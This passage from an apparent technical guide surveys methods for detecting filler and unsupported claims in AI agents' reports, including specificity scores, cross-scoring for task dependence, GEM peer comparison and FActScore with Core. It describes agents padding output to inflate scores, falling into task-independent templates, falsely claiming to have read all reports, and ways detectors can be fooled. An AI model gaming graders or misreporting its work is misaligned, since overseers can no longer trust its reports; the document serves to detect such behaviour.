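The training labels came from an earlier project on how sentences in the *Wall Street Journal* relate to one another. Where a second sentence gave an example or details of the first, Li and Nenkova treated the first as general and the second as specific, which gave them 2,796 examples without new labelling. They then trained each classifier on new sentences that the other had labelled with high confidence. Accuracy stopped improving after about 34,000 added sentences.

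SpeciTeller correctly classified 81.6% of 885 news sentences that people had labelled as general or specific, compared with 77.4% for the previous best system and 54.6% for calling every sentence specific. For general sentences, which a filler detector needs to find, its precision was 81% and its recall was 78%. This was a clear advance in 2015 because SpeciTeller, unlike the older system, didn't need a full grammatical analysis. However, all the test sentences came from the same kind of newspaper text as the training data.

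### Ko and colleagues and the dull-reply problem

In *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, Ko, Durrett and Li (2019) tried to make a specificity predictor work on text other than news without labelling any of that text for training. They started with 4,300 labelled news sentences and gave a neural network both the words and SpeciTeller's countable features. During training, two copies of the network received the same sentence with different random changes, such as deleted words, and a penalty applied when their scores differed. This penalty needs no labels, so training could also use thousands of unlabelled tweets or reviews. SpeciTeller's scores cluster near 0 and 1, whereas people put most sentences in the middle. A second penalty pulled the average and spread of the network's scores towards those of human ratings.

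Crowdworkers rated about 2,750 sentences from three sources for the test. The table shows rank correlations with their average ratings.

| Source | Sentence length alone | SpeciTeller | Ko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.445 | 0.553 | 0.676 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.676 | 0.633 | 0.750 |
| Movie reviews | 0.581 | 0.575 | 0.702 |

Word count did better than SpeciTeller on both kinds of review. Developers should therefore always report length as a baseline, because a predictor that can't beat it adds nothing, and an agent can easily produce long filler.

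Ko and colleagues also applied their predictor to the dull replies that chatbots of the time gave. Models trained on film dialogue tended to produce filler such as "I don't know", which fit almost any question. The usual remedy was to remove short replies from the training data, on the theory that short replies are the generic ones.

The researchers trained two chatbots on question-and-answer pairs from film subtitles. For the first, they removed replies of fewer than five words, which made up about half of the data. For the second, they removed the same number of replies, but chose those their predictor rated least specific. They then adjusted both chatbots so that their answers had the same average length. Crowdworkers compared the answers to 388 questions and judged the second chatbot's answer more informative in 38.9% of cases and the first's in 29.0%, with the rest tied. They rated the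 second's answer better overall in 34.7% of cases and the first's in 28.9%.

So specificity picked out dull replies better than length did, though the gain was modest. Excluding ties, the second chatbot won about 57% of the comparisons on informativeness. The experiment used the score to clean training data, not to judge individual answers. Nobody checked whether the more specific replies were true, which matters at the plant even though it hardly matters in film dialogue.

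### What happens on technical documents

An incident report has little in common with a newspaper article or a restaurant review. In *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026) tested whether the predictors still work on text closer to what agents write. They scored 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and from the documentation for GitHub (a site for sharing code), Ansible (a tool for configuring computers) and the Python programming language. They ran SpeciTeller unchanged and adapted a later version of Ko and colleagues' program to each collection three times. The second column of averages below combines those three runs.

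| Collection | Average SpeciTeller score | Average score from the adapted program | Rank agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.753 | 0.349 | 0.510 |
| Python | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.443 |
| GitHub | 0.496 | 0.399 | 0.070 |
| Ansible | 0.426 | 0.370 | −0.066 |

Two programs meant to measure specificity produced almost unrelated rankings of the GitHub and Ansible sentences. SpeciTeller rated Wikipedia the most specific collection, while the adapted program rated GitHub's documentation highest. D'Antonio and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing sentences dominated by links, commands and other fragments, and again after adjusting for sentence length. The scores changed, but the programs still disagreed.

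Some of it may come from a faulty copy of the second program. Ko and colleagues' trained 2019 model is no longer available, and the later code uses a partly different training method. When D'Antonio and colleagues ran that code on the original test data, its correlations with human ratings were 0.469 for Twitter, 0.614 for Yelp and 0.262 for movie reviews, all well below the published figures. Sentence length alone would have correlated better with the ratings for both Yelp and movie reviews. The three runs also varied widely on the Python documentation, with averages of 0.422, 0.068 and 0.357. The study is therefore weak evidence against the 2019 system, though it gives developers strong reason to be wary of the version they can download today.

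SpeciTeller looked better against human ratings. Three people rated 40 sentences each from the GitHub and Ansible documentation, and SpeciTeller's rank correlation with their combined ratings was 0.715 for GitHub and 0.480 for Ansible. With so few sentences, the Ansible correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.72. The researchers had also chosen sentences with very low, middling and very high SpeciTeller scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than random sampling. The top scores were also unreliable, since Ansible sentences that scored about 1.0 received lower human ratings than those that scored about 0.57.

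The raters often disagreed. Weighted kappa between pairs was 0.20 to 0.30 for Ansible and 0.07 to 0.49 for GitHub. The raters were not experts and were instructed to go by first impressions. People can agree much more closely with a checklist. Lugini and Litman (2017), in *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion*, had annotators look for four things in students' remarks about a book, such as a focus on one character or a chain of reasons. Two pairs reached weighted kappas of 0.71 and 0.90.

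D'Antonio and colleagues also edited sentences by hand to test whether the scores changed as expected. SpeciTeller's score rose for every GitHub sentence that gained detail and for 75% of the Ansible ones. Formatting may have affected some of these results. One Ansible sentence's score fell from 0.960 to 0.127 after an edit removed a file name, a web link and the code-style punctuation around them. The file name was real detail, but much of the rest was markup. Removing markup before scoring is sensible because agents often add a lot of it.

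### Choosing between revisions

The study's most practical test was whether SpeciTeller could help choose between revisions. For each of 60 sentences, a language model was told to make the sentence more specific, make it less specific or keep it about the same. The model wrote three revisions without seeing any scores, and SpeciTeller picked one. One of the researchers, who knew neither the instruction nor the scores, judged whether each revision had followed the instruction. The baseline was always taking the first revision.

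With revisions from Google's Gemma model, the ones SpeciTeller chose followed the instruction in 50 of 60 cases (83.3%), compared with 43 (71.7%) for the first revision, a gain of 11.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 21.7). With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, SpeciTeller's choices followed it in 34 cases (56.7%) and the first revision in 31 (51.7%), a gain of 5.0 points (95% interval −6.7 to 16.7). The GPT-OSS-120B interval includes both zero and the gain measured with Gemma, so the results don't show that SpeciTeller works for one model and fails for the other.

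Nearly all of the gain with Gemma came from requests for more detail. Choosing a revision with SpeciTeller got six more of those 18 cases right than taking the first revision, but made no difference on the 20 requests to keep the level of detail. The study did not test picking the longest revision when the request is for more detail. Length did well on Yelp and movie reviews, so that rule might have achieved much of the same gain.

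This result suggests that a specificity score may help someone checking an agent's work find the most detailed of several drafts of one report, but it doesn't support using a fixed cut-off across different kinds of document. When Lugini and Litman divided SpeciTeller's scores for classroom remarks into low, medium and high specificity, they searched the same labelled remarks for the best boundaries and found 0.02 and 0.78. A cut-off of 0.5 would have done badly at separating low from medium. A developer at the plant would need to set the boundary using the plant's own reports.

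### Correct answers that are short or general

A low score can also mean that the right answer has little detail. If the 52 hours of downtime had been spread evenly over eight parts, "No single part stands out" would be correct and useful, but it has no names or numbers, so every method in this section would score it much like B. The scores can also disagree on a very short answer. "V-204" alone answers the plant's question and has an entity share of 1.0, but SpeciTeller might well rate it as general because it uses sentence length as a feature.

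Good writers often leave out detail deliberately. Li and Nenkova cite earlier research in which human summaries were less specific than the original articles, while machine summaries of the time were more specific. In another study they cite, exceptional science journalism was more general than other science journalism. A detector that penalised every general sentence would penalise a good executive summary.

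Other general answers are correct but useless, such as Huang and colleagues' example, "Paris is located on the earth". This sentence has low informativeness, meaning that it tells readers little they didn't already know. The difference between it and "No single part stands out" is what the reader already knew, which a score computed from the text alone cannot account for.

A newer measure, GranuScore, rates the granularity of a text, which Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) define in *Granuscore* as the level of abstraction at which the text refers to things. Higher scores mean coarser references. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. Granularity is different from the amount of detail. Adding "and set a new record" to a sentence about "the skateboarder" makes the sentence more specific but doesn't change the granularity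 of that reference.

GranuScore uses a neural network that places general concepts near the centre of a mathematical space and specific ones further out. It measures a phrase's distance from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference points. Decision trees trained on answers at different levels of detail convert those measurements into a score. Given two phrases from the test data, often about unrelated subjects, GranuScore identified the more specific one 83.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4.1 mini.

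It is less suited to catching filler in long documents. By default, the program leaves out the coarsest fifth of the sentences, so a report could contain several paragraphs like B without affecting its score. The program also depends on WordNet, a general dictionary of concepts, which is unlikely to help with valve numbers. D'Antonio and colleagues found that its rankings matched people's ratings fairly well on the Ansible sentences (0.612) but not at all on the GitHub ones (0.017).

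Ellinger and colleagues also scored language models' answers to 16,689 questions. Wrong answers were slightly more detailed than correct ones, with average scores of 66.0 and 69.6. This may be partly because the models failed more often on questions that called for a detailed answer. A filter that accepted only the more detailed answers would still have favoured wrong ones, and training an agent to score as more detailed could encourage more inventions like C.

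A developer can make general answers less likely to score like filler by changing what the task asks for. If the plant requires figures to support each conclusion, the agent has to write something like "No single part stands out: each of the eight caused 6.5 of the 52 hours." That sentence doesn't score like filler, and the engineers can look up its figures in the reports.

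## Testing whether the output depends on the task

A program can test for filler directly by checking whether the text would fit other tasks equally well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) describes an extreme case of filler, in which 5 of 31 reviews that a Llama model wrote of *Nature Communications* papers degenerated into short sentences of praise. One review ended with 64 such sentences in a row, including "The study has been well-designed and well-executed." A reader couldn't tell from those sentences which paper the model was reviewing.

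Task dependence is how far an output changes when the task changes. The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing, here the output, tells you about another, here the task. For a text z written for a task x, the quantity to estimate is

log p(z | x) − log p(z)

where p(z | x) is the probability of the text given its own task and p(z) is its average probability across all tasks. Mutual information is the average of this difference over many texts and tasks. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Filler is about as likely under any task, so its difference is close to zero.

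### Scoring every text against every task

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, estimated this quantity for AI agents during reinforcement learning. Their method, cross-scoring, has five steps:

1. Take P tasks and collect G texts that the agent wrote for each.
2. Score each text under every task. The program puts a task in a language model's prompt, feeds in the finished text token by token, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens. The results form a matrix L, where L(i, k, j) is the log-likelihood of the k-th text for task i when the prompt contains task j.
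3. Read off the matched score, L(i, k, i), which is the text's log-likelihood under its own task.
4. Calculate the marginal score, log [(1/P) Σⱼ exp L(i, k, j)]. This is the logarithm of the text's average likelihood over all P tasks.
5. Subtract the marginal score from the matched score, and average over all texts.

The same matrix gives retrieval accuracy, the share of texts that are most likely under their own task. If the texts contain no trace of their tasks, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P for P tasks, or 1.56% for 64 tasks. The main training runs used 8 tasks with 16 texts each, so chance was 12.5% and each matrix had 1,024 entries.

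### Why varied wording can hide a template

A developer might hope to catch templates by checking whether an agent's texts are varied. The following identity shows why this can fail:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the outputs, or how varied they are overall. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between task and output. H(Z | X) is the variety that remains among outputs for the same task. So an agent's outputs can vary because its tasks differ or because it rewords the same template at random.

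Suppose two agents each receive one of four tasks, all equally common. One agent has four stock paragraphs and picks one at random. The other has one specific answer for each task and always gives it.

| Agent | H(Z) | H(Z \| X) | I(X; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a stock paragraph at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Writes one specific answer per task | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Both agents produce four different texts in equal proportions, but when a single task is repeated, the agent with the stock paragraphs produces more variety. Developers often monitor this variety within a task, H(Z | X), during training as a sign of health, and here it would wrongly make that agent look healthier. Wang and colleagues call high H(Z | X) with low mutual information between task and text, I(X; Z), "template collapse".

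### What Wang and colleagues found

The researchers trained small open models, mostly Qwen2.5-3B, on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks. Across runs with different settings, the best of their mutual information measures had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Without any countermeasure, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, while H(Z | X) stayed high. A format check would have missed the problem, because in some runs with low mutual information the output still followed the required format almost perfectly.

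A correlation of 0.39 allows large exceptions. The paper compares a dozen ways of selecting training data for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The run with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest retrieval accuracy (0.36), while the run with the lowest success rate (16%) had the highest retrieval accuracy (0.91). Evidently, an agent can respond to the details of a puzzle and still solve it badly.

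Wang and colleagues also tested only the reasoning that a model writes before each action, not finished reports, and the model being trained scored its own text. Their results are a good reason to try cross-scoring on deliverables, but they don't show how accurate it would be there.

Their explanation for template collapse may well apply to agents that write reports. If all attempts at a task earn nearly the same reward, the rewards don't show which attempt was better. Other parts of the training objective, which keep the model stable, still act on every task in the same way and gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different tasks. Training only on tasks with varied rewards raised Qwen2.5-3B's peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. A grader that gives every tidy report about the same mark could push an agent towards filler in the same way.

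The paper's appendix proves that if an agent replaces a share α of its work with text that ignores the task, mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) of its earlier value. For example, if an agent starts writing filler for 30% of its tasks, mutual information falls by at least 30%. This result is useful for monitoring, but a falling average doesn't identify the bad deliverables, so a detector also needs the score of each text.

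### An example with three plants

Suppose three plants ask the same question, each with its own incident reports. An agent could answer the first plant with either a substantive text or filler. For each plant, the table shows the log-likelihood of both texts when the prompt contains that plant's brief and reports.

| Text for plant 1 | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Matched minus marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
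| Substantive | −120 | −210 | −220 | 1.10 nats |
| Filler | −130.0 | −130.2 | −130.1 | 0.10 nats |

For the substantive text, plants 2 and 3 add almost nothing to the average likelihood. The marginal score is therefore −120 + log(1/3), or −121.10, which is 1.10 below the matched score. For the filler, the three likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 0.82 : 0.90. Their average is 0.91 times the first, so the marginal score is −log 0.91, or about 0.10, below the matched score.

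Retrieval accuracy alone would not catch the filler. Both texts are most likely under plant 1, so both count as correct, even though the filler's lead is only 0.1 nats. Across many filler texts, the most likely plant would probably be the wrong one about two times in three, but that doesn't help someone checking a single deliverable.

The difference has a ceiling of log P, because a text's own task is always one of the P tasks in the average. The ceiling is 1.10 nats for three tasks, 2.08 for eight and 4.16 for 64. In the example, the substantive text reaches the ceiling of 1.10. If plant 1's name in the title gave the filler a lead of 10 nats, the filler would also score 1.10. A score at the ceiling therefore means that something in the text identifies the task, possibly a single word. A developer can tell the two texts apart by scoring each sentence separately or by reporting the lead over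 the next most likely task, which is 90 nats for the substantive text and 10 for the filler with the name.

In most of their measures, Wang and colleagues divide the score by the number of tokens, which lowers the maximum score to log P divided by that number. When two reports are both specific enough for their tasks to be identified, the longer one gets the lower score, so the undivided version is safer for deliverables of different lengths.

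The other tasks have to be similar to the real one. If the alternatives were a tax return and a wedding speech, the phrase "proactive maintenance" would be enough to match Deliverable B, the filler, with the plant. If the alternatives use the same brief with other plants' reports, the phrase doesn't help identify the right task. The prompt must include the reports as well as the brief, because otherwise "V-204" would be improbable under every task, including the right one.

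With the reports in the prompt, Deliverable A (correct) would score near the ceiling and B near zero. Deliverable C (invented) would probably score low too, because pump P-117 is about equally unlikely under all three tasks. If plant 2 had a pump P-117, C would match plant 2 better, which would suggest that the agent had mixed up its files. Deliverable D (overclaim) would pass, because "V-204" identifies the plant. Its false claim that the agent reviewed all eight reports would hardly affect the score, because it would fit any plant with eight reports.

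### Comparing a deliverable with a peer's answer

Cross-scoring needs several similar tasks. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a second answer to the same task. Its measure, GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information), tests how much reading the candidate's answer helps in predicting a peer's answer. GEM is designed for work that has no official right answer, such as reviews of research papers.

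First, GPT-4o rewrites both answers as plain lists of points so that a shared style doesn't count as shared information. A second language model then estimates the probability of the peer's list with and without the candidate's list in its prompt. If x is the candidate's list and y is the peer's, then

GEM(x, y) = log Pr(y | x) − log Pr(y)

Two reviews of one paper will share its topic even if neither reviewer read past the abstract. A variant, GEM-S, removes this overlap by putting a synopsis s of the task in the prompt both times:

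GEM-S(x, y) = log Pr(y | x, s) − log Pr(y | s)

The synopsis is the abstract for a paper and would be the brief for the plant. Suppose another agent reads all eight reports and answers "V-204, with 31 of 52 hours", and that the log-probability of this answer is −40 with nothing else in the prompt and −30 with the brief. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Deliverable in the prompt | Log-probability of peer's answer | GEM | Log-probability with brief | GEM-S |
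|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −6 | 34 | −5 | 25 |
| B (filler) | −34 | 6 | −30 | 0 |
| C (invented) | −32 | 8 | −31 | −1 |
| D (overclaim) | −20 | 20 | −17 | 13 |

B scores 6 on GEM because it shows that the subject is downtime at a plant, but it scores zero on GEM-S because the brief already shows that. C names the wrong part and makes the peer's answer slightly harder to predict. D scores about half as much as A because it gives the right valve but the wrong hours, though the score doesn't show the overclaim.

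Applying GEM to reports like these requires changing the rewriting step. Xu and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to leave out specific details of the paper, such as its methods and findings. That is reasonable for comparing reviewers' opinions, but at the plant it would delete task-specific details such as "V-204".

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same difference of log-probabilities to a group of answers. It sums the differences over all pairs of answers and over several scoring models, and uses the totals to evaluate and train models.

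### Agreement with an instructor's grades

Xu and colleagues tested GEM on about 180 reviews that students in a graduate machine learning class wrote of one another's project proposals. The instructor had graded each review A, B or C. They used GEM to score each review against the others of the same proposal, then calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the grades.

| Method | Rank correlation with grades |
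|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.023 |
| GEM without the rewriting step | 0.300 |
| GEM | 0.431 |
| GEM-S | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.537 |

Rewriting the reviews helped, and removing information already in the abstract apparently helped too. The GPT-4o judge, which graded each review directly, did best, but its 0.058 lead over GEM-S could easily be chance with so few reviews from one class.

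### Damaging and padding the text

A score's correlation with grades doesn't show what affects the score. To test this, Xu and colleagues edited human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Some edits should lower the score, and others should leave it unchanged. The table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
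|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.417 | −0.308 | −0.206 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
| Reword with GPT-4o | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

The judge was much better at detecting missing sentences, which leave a review disjointed. But it rated reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract above reviews by people who had the whole paper. An abstract-only review closely resembles D. The judge also gave higher scores to padded reviews, a weakness that other LLM judges share.

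In the abstract-only comparison, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the substitutes and people wrote the originals, so some of the judge's preference may be for machine-written prose. But rewording by GPT-4o or Llama raised the judge's scores by at most 0.19, so style probably doesn't explain most of the 0.715.

These differences are averages over hundreds of reviews, but a detector has to judge one deliverable at a time. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of d standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the abstract-only reviews, GEM-S would have an AUROC of 0.66 and the judge 0.31, which is worse than guessing. GEM-S is therefore suited to comparing two agents over many tasks, but a low score on one report is weak evidence against that report.

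The protection against padding also depends on which model does the rewriting. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.2 90B, adding meaningless sentences raised GEM by 0.138 and GEM-S by 0.112, and GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.274. Developers should repeat the padding test whenever they change this model.

Changing the scoring model also changes the scores themselves. Reviews by Claude 3 Opus averaged 25.8 on GEM when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored them and 60.9 when the 8-billion version did. The two scoring models ranked the reviewing models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but a cut-off chosen for one scoring model would not work for the other.

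### Asking whether two answers share a source

GEM requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace them with a question. They show a model, GPT-4o-mini, two answers and ask whether both appear to come from the same source. Half of the test is on genuine pairs and half on shuffled pairs, whose answers come from different sources. The score is

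(share of genuine pairs recognised) + (share of shuffled pairs rejected) − 1

A model that recognises 90% of genuine pairs and rejects 80% of shuffled ones gives a score of 0.70. Guessing gives zero.

The researchers had a model write translations, summaries and peer reviews under about 30 different instructions, some faithful and some lazy or misleading. One instruction asked for news summaries generic enough to apply to many articles. These scored 0.386, compared with 0.702 for faithful summaries.

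The method worked less well on single items. The researchers measured how well it separated pairs of faithful answers from pairs with one faithful and one bad answer. AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77 on the translation and summary datasets but only 0.544 on peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one may well do better. The peer reviews also had a particular problem with echoes of the source, discussed below.

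### Swap and shuffle controls

A developer can use any score that compares a deliverable with a task to test whether the deliverable depends on its task. The developer scores the deliverable against its own task, then against a different one, and checks whether the score drops.

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's feedback on thousands of papers was specific to each paper. (*Machine Bullshit* has a different Liang as its first author.) The researchers used GPT-4 both to write the feedback and to match its criticisms with those of human reviewers. For papers in *Nature* journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment by a given reviewer, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers. When the researchers instead compared GPT-4's feedback with human reviews of a different paper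 from the same journal and subject area, the overlap fell to 0.43%. For ICLR papers, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%.

This shows that the comments made by both GPT-4 and the reviewers were specific to the paper, but it shows much less about the rest. About 69% of the comments on the *Nature* papers did not match the given reviewer, and both percentages could have been the same even if all of those comments had been filler. Only 31% of the researchers who tried the system on their own papers found its feedback at least as specific as that of peer reviewers.

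Xu and colleagues ran a similar control on Yelp restaurant reviews. They replaced each review with one of a different restaurant, so the text clearly no longer depended on the task. GEM fell by 0.516 standard deviations, GEM-S by 0.283 and the GPT-4o judge's score by 0.204. By the same bell-curve conversion, GEM's AUROC is only 0.64. The drops may be small because two diners can have little in common to report, even about the same restaurant. A developer should run this swap before using any detector, because a method that can't recognise an answer to the wrong task is unlikely to recognise filler.

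If a deliverable's score doesn't drop when it is checked against another task's source material, either the deliverable is filler or the score is insensitive. Including a deliverable known to be good helps to distinguish the two. For example, if a good deliverable based on one plant's reports scores just as well against another plant's reports, the score is insensitive.

Removing the input is an even simpler control. A survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, describes its use in DiscoveryBench, which tests AI systems on finding hypotheses in data. A Llama-3 model scored 11.5 without the data, and a system that had the data scored 12.1. Nearly all of the 12.1 could therefore come from the wording of the question and the descriptions of the data. At the plant, a developer can run the agent again without the eight reports. If it still writes B, it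 doesn't need the reports to produce that text.

### Echoes and inventions

Repeating the brief is an easy way to make a text depend on the task. The table shows how much this can matter in Xu and colleagues' results. It gives the average scores of reviews by two 2024 models as the researchers removed more of what the paper's authors had already written.

| Reviewing model | GEM | After removing the abstract | After also removing the strengths and weaknesses the authors named |
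|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.77 | 11.52 | 5.89 |
| Gemini Pro | 14.73 | 4.09 | −0.26 |

Opus lost more than three quarters of its score, and Gemini Pro lost all of its score. Several models scored higher than the average human reviewer on plain GEM, but human reviewers scored highest once the researchers had removed everything in the table.

Echoes probably also explain Robertson and Koyejo's poor result on peer reviews. Reviews that a model wrote from extremely brief notes scored 0.894, almost the same as the 0.901 for faithful reviews. Every review had to begin with a summary of the paper, and the summary alone is enough to show that two reviews are about the same paper. Someone checking agents' reports should therefore delete any restatement of the task before scoring them.

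Invented details are harder to screen out. C would score low only because nothing in it comes from the plant's reports. The sentence "Valve V-204 failed because of a worn seal" would score well under cross-scoring even if none of the reports gave a cause, because the valve's number ties it to the task. Robertson and Koyejo found the same weakness. Reviews that misreported a paper's results scored 0.893, and news summaries with hints of an invented conspiracy scored 0.623, close to the 0.636 for human-written summaries. The researchers also warn that an agent could raise its score by packing in details from the source, useful or not, but they did not test this.

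Good work can also get a low score. If 95% of invoices deserve approval, a perfect agent that answers only "approve" or "reject" gives just 0.29 bits of information per invoice on average. The right answer is usually the same, so the output can't depend much on the task. As with specificity scores, the remedy is for the task to require evidence, in this case the line of the invoice that determined the answer.

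### When the peers have no information either

GEM measures agreement with a peer, so it is reliable only if the peer has done the work. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that if every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's output, GPT-4o could unfairly receive the highest score. Suppose three other agents at the plant also stopped after the same three reports. All of them would answer "14 of 20 hours", and D's answer would predict theirs better than the answer from A, the only agent that had read everything.

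Copies of one model are especially risky as peers. The theory behind GEM assumes that two answers are independent once the task is fixed, but two copies of a model share the same biases. If both often recommend proactive maintenance, B helps to predict the other copy's report, and including the brief in the prompt may not remove the effect. Peers should come from a different model or, for a sample of tasks, from the plant's engineers.

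A swap can also separate shared habits from shared facts. The developer compares how well the deliverable predicts a peer's answer for the same plant and a peer's answer for a different plant. B would predict both about equally well. A would predict the different plant's answer much less well, because that answer doesn't mention V-204 or its 31 hours.

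## Checking the content against what the task required

A deliverable can depend closely on its task and still be wrong. Deliverable D, the overclaim, passes a swap test even though its hours cover only three of the eight reports. To catch such errors, a checker lists what the reader needs from this task, splits the deliverable into single statements, and determines whether the sources support each statement and whether the reader can use it.

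The checker should list what the task required before opening the deliverable, because fluent writing can make whatever topics it covers look like the right ones. The plant's list has three questions: which part caused the most downtime, how many of the total hours it caused, and whether the figures cover all eight reports.

### Factual precision

An atomic claim is a single checkable statement extracted from a longer text. Deliverable A, the correct answer, contains three: V-204 caused the most downtime, it caused 31 hours, and total downtime was 52 hours. Splitting a text into atomic claims is useful because many sentences are only partly true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts.

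Their measure, also called FActScore, is the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's score is the average of f over the prompts it answered. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well. When people checked the biographies, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

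Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker that retrieves passages from the source and asks a language model whether each claim is true. They report an error below two percentage points, but only when the best version of the checker is chosen for each model being scored. This is also the error in a model's average score, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Random verdicts would have missed the true average by only 7.5 points for InstructGPT and 8.3 for ChatGPT, while one version with retrieval missed ChatGPT's average by 17.1. The small error is therefore weak evidence that the checker judges single claims well, which a detector needs to do.

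Retrieval also works poorly for the plant's question. The correct total, 52 hours, is a sum over all eight reports, so no single report contains it. A checker that sees a few passages at a time might reject A's correct total and accept D's if it retrieved the three reports that D's agent read. The checker needs all eight reports and a program that adds up the hours.

### How trivial claims inflate the score

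Deliverable C, the one with the invented pump, makes three claims and all are unsupported, so its precision is zero. If the agent added 12 true but obvious claims, such as "the plant has valves" and "the incidents caused downtime", precision would rise to 12/15, or 80%.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can learn this trick. They trained two small models to write biographies full of obvious statements, or to repeat the facts most likely to be true. Their correction, Core, decides which claims should count before anyone checks them:

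1. List statements that are true of almost any subject of this kind. For biographies, these include "X is a person" and "X is famous".
2. Give each claim c the weight w(c) = −log P(c | listed statements). A claim that the listed statements make nearly certain gets a weight close to zero.
3. Discard claims that follow from the listed statements. From the rest, choose the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another.
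4. Calculate precision on that set.

Suppose 50 parts in the plant are equally likely to have caused the most downtime. The claim "V-204 caused the most downtime" has a probability of 1/50 and a weight of ln 50, or 3.9. "Several factors contributed", from Deliverable B, the filler, might have a probability of 0.98 and a weight of 0.02. The claim about pump P-117 would have the same weight as the one about V-204, but checking it against the reports would rule it out.

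| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the correction, GPT-2's text scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, even though it contained almost no information. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but never on the corrected version.

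These experiments show that Core resists padding, but not that its results match human judgments of informativeness, because they included no human ratings. Core may also discard too much. Scores for ordinary answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, which suggests that the claims Core removed were more often true than the ones it kept.

A developer also has to decide what to do when no claims are left, as would probably happen with B. FActScore leaves unanswered prompts out of the average. Leaving B out would hide the filler, so a detector should flag an output with no claims left as a failure.

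An informative claim can still be useless. Suppose the reports correctly mention that the plant installed V-204 in 2019. The date is hard to guess, but it doesn't help answer the question. Core has an optional setting that gives no weight to claims from irrelevant sentences.

### Newer versions and the problem of splitting

Several newer tools keep the basic method and change one part of it. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version. *VeriFastScore* (2025) extracts and checks all the claims in a single model call. It builds on VeriScore, which skips claims that no source could confirm or refute, such as B's advice to adopt proactive maintenance. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights each claim by importance and calculates precision as the weight of the true claims divided by the weight of all claims. A wrong part number can then lower precision more than a wrong date.

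Splitting can create errors. *MedScore* (2025) lists faults in claims extracted from medical answers, including lost conditions and vague references. An agent at the plant might write that V-204 caused the most downtime "in the three reports I could open". If the program drops the quoted words, the claim is no longer supported. *TriQua* (2026) therefore checks whether extracted claims keep their context and qualifiers, and also compares its scores with human judgments of factuality. A developer can find many of these faults by reading the extracted claims for about twenty deliverables.

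### Measuring what is missing

Precision doesn't measure omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that gets the facts right but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A deliverable with one correct, informative claim has 100% precision even if the task called for ten.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add recall, the share of needed facts that the text contains. Their program retrieves sources, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic (s). The importance of a fact is

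α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the text covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. Here is an invented example for the plant, with α and β both ½.

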